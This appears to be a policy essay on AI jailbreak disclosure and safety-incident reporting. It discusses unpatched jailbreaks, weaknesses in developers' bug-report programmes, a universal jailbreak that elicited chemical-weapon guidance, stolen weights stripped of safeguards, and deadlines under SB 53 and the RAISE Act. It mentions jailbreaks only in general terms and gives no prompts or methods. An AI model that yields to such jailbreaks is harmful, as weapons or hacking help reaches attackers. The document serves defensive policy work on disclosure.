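Providers don't always patch known jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues concluded that the flaw behind the old jailbreak for DeepSeek's models remained completely unpatched in V4-Pro. When a provider leaves a public jailbreak open, its customers and regulators should plan as if the safeguards in the affected domain did not exist.

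Stolen weights justify the most pessimistic assumption, because the thief can remove every safeguard and the developer can't patch the stolen copy. The developer can still warn governments and use its own copy to look for the software flaws the stolen one would find, so defenders can fix them first. CNAS suggests that governments help protect the systems attackers are likely to target. These measures work much better against hacking than against biological weapons.

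The exception is a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download. METR's (2025) template for company safety policies, based on the European code of practice, calls for protecting unreleased weights but exempts models less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. The reasoning is the same as in the Log4Shell example. A company relying on the exemption should compare the models in the domain it is worried about, because a model that is weaker overall might still be unusually good at hacking.

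### Why it is hard to report a jailbreak

Providers can't patch a jailbreak they don't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outside researchers often have no safe way to report one. Both have reported jailbreaks or run teams that do (Gleave heads FAR.AI), so they would benefit from better disclosure terms, but they also have direct experience with the current ones.

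By one account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both run programmes that pay researchers for finding weapons-related jailbreaks. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the finding for grading against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. If the jailbreak also works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company.

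Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes or have no such programme. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's products have a button for marking a reply as unsafe, but no way to describe the method that produced it.

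Google argues that disclosure programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. The argument has some merit, since a software company can often remove a bug completely, while a developer that trains a classifier on one jailbreak may miss the next version. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic patched Fable in less than three weeks, which suggests a company under pressure can act quickly, although we don't know how many variants got through.

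The company that receives a report usually also decides how serious it is. It has a reason to rate the problem as minor, because a universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and perhaps a reason not to answer at all, because a written record could help someone suing it later. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, but Gleave says they still dispute how severe its findings are and decide alone when to fix the problems.

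Anthropic's new programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic set this programme up after the suspension and still has nothing like it for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

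They want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify all the affected companies and the government together, and publish how long each company took to respond. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports and coordinating fixes between companies. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same system.

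A clearinghouse seems well worth having for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But the usual secrecy period in software security, a few months, would need to change. That is far too long to leave a biological jailbreak open, and it may be too soon to publish the details if variants still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and dangerous outputs may have to stay secret indefinitely.

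### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). If both reporting periods had started when the government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, New York's deadline would have been 15 June and California's 27 June, three days before the controls ended. Fifteen days is very slow for a jailbreak that is spreading online, though SB 53 shortens the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

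But a jailbreak may never trigger California's reporting deadline. Under SB 53, as enacted in 2025, most kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. A jailbreak would count if it led to a catastrophe, but Amazon's bypass probably would not have qualified. Theft of a leading model's weights, the one failure nobody can reverse, would not have to be reported until it resulted in death or injury.

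A better rule would set reporting deadlines by what the failure exposes. A developer might have 24 hours to report stolen weights or a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, a few days to report a universal jailbreak for hacking, and no duty to report a bypass that gives users nothing beyond what existing tools offer. METR's template already ties reporting times to the severity of the incident. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the resulting safeguards for testing, but it hasn't set a specific deadline.

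Reports under these laws go to the authorities, so a company that builds on a hosted model might first learn of a failure from the news, or from an error message when the model goes offline. It can ask for prompt notice of failures in its contract. It should also keep a second provider's model tested and ready, because customers who relied on Fable 5 in June lost it without warning and couldn't have known it would return in 19 days.
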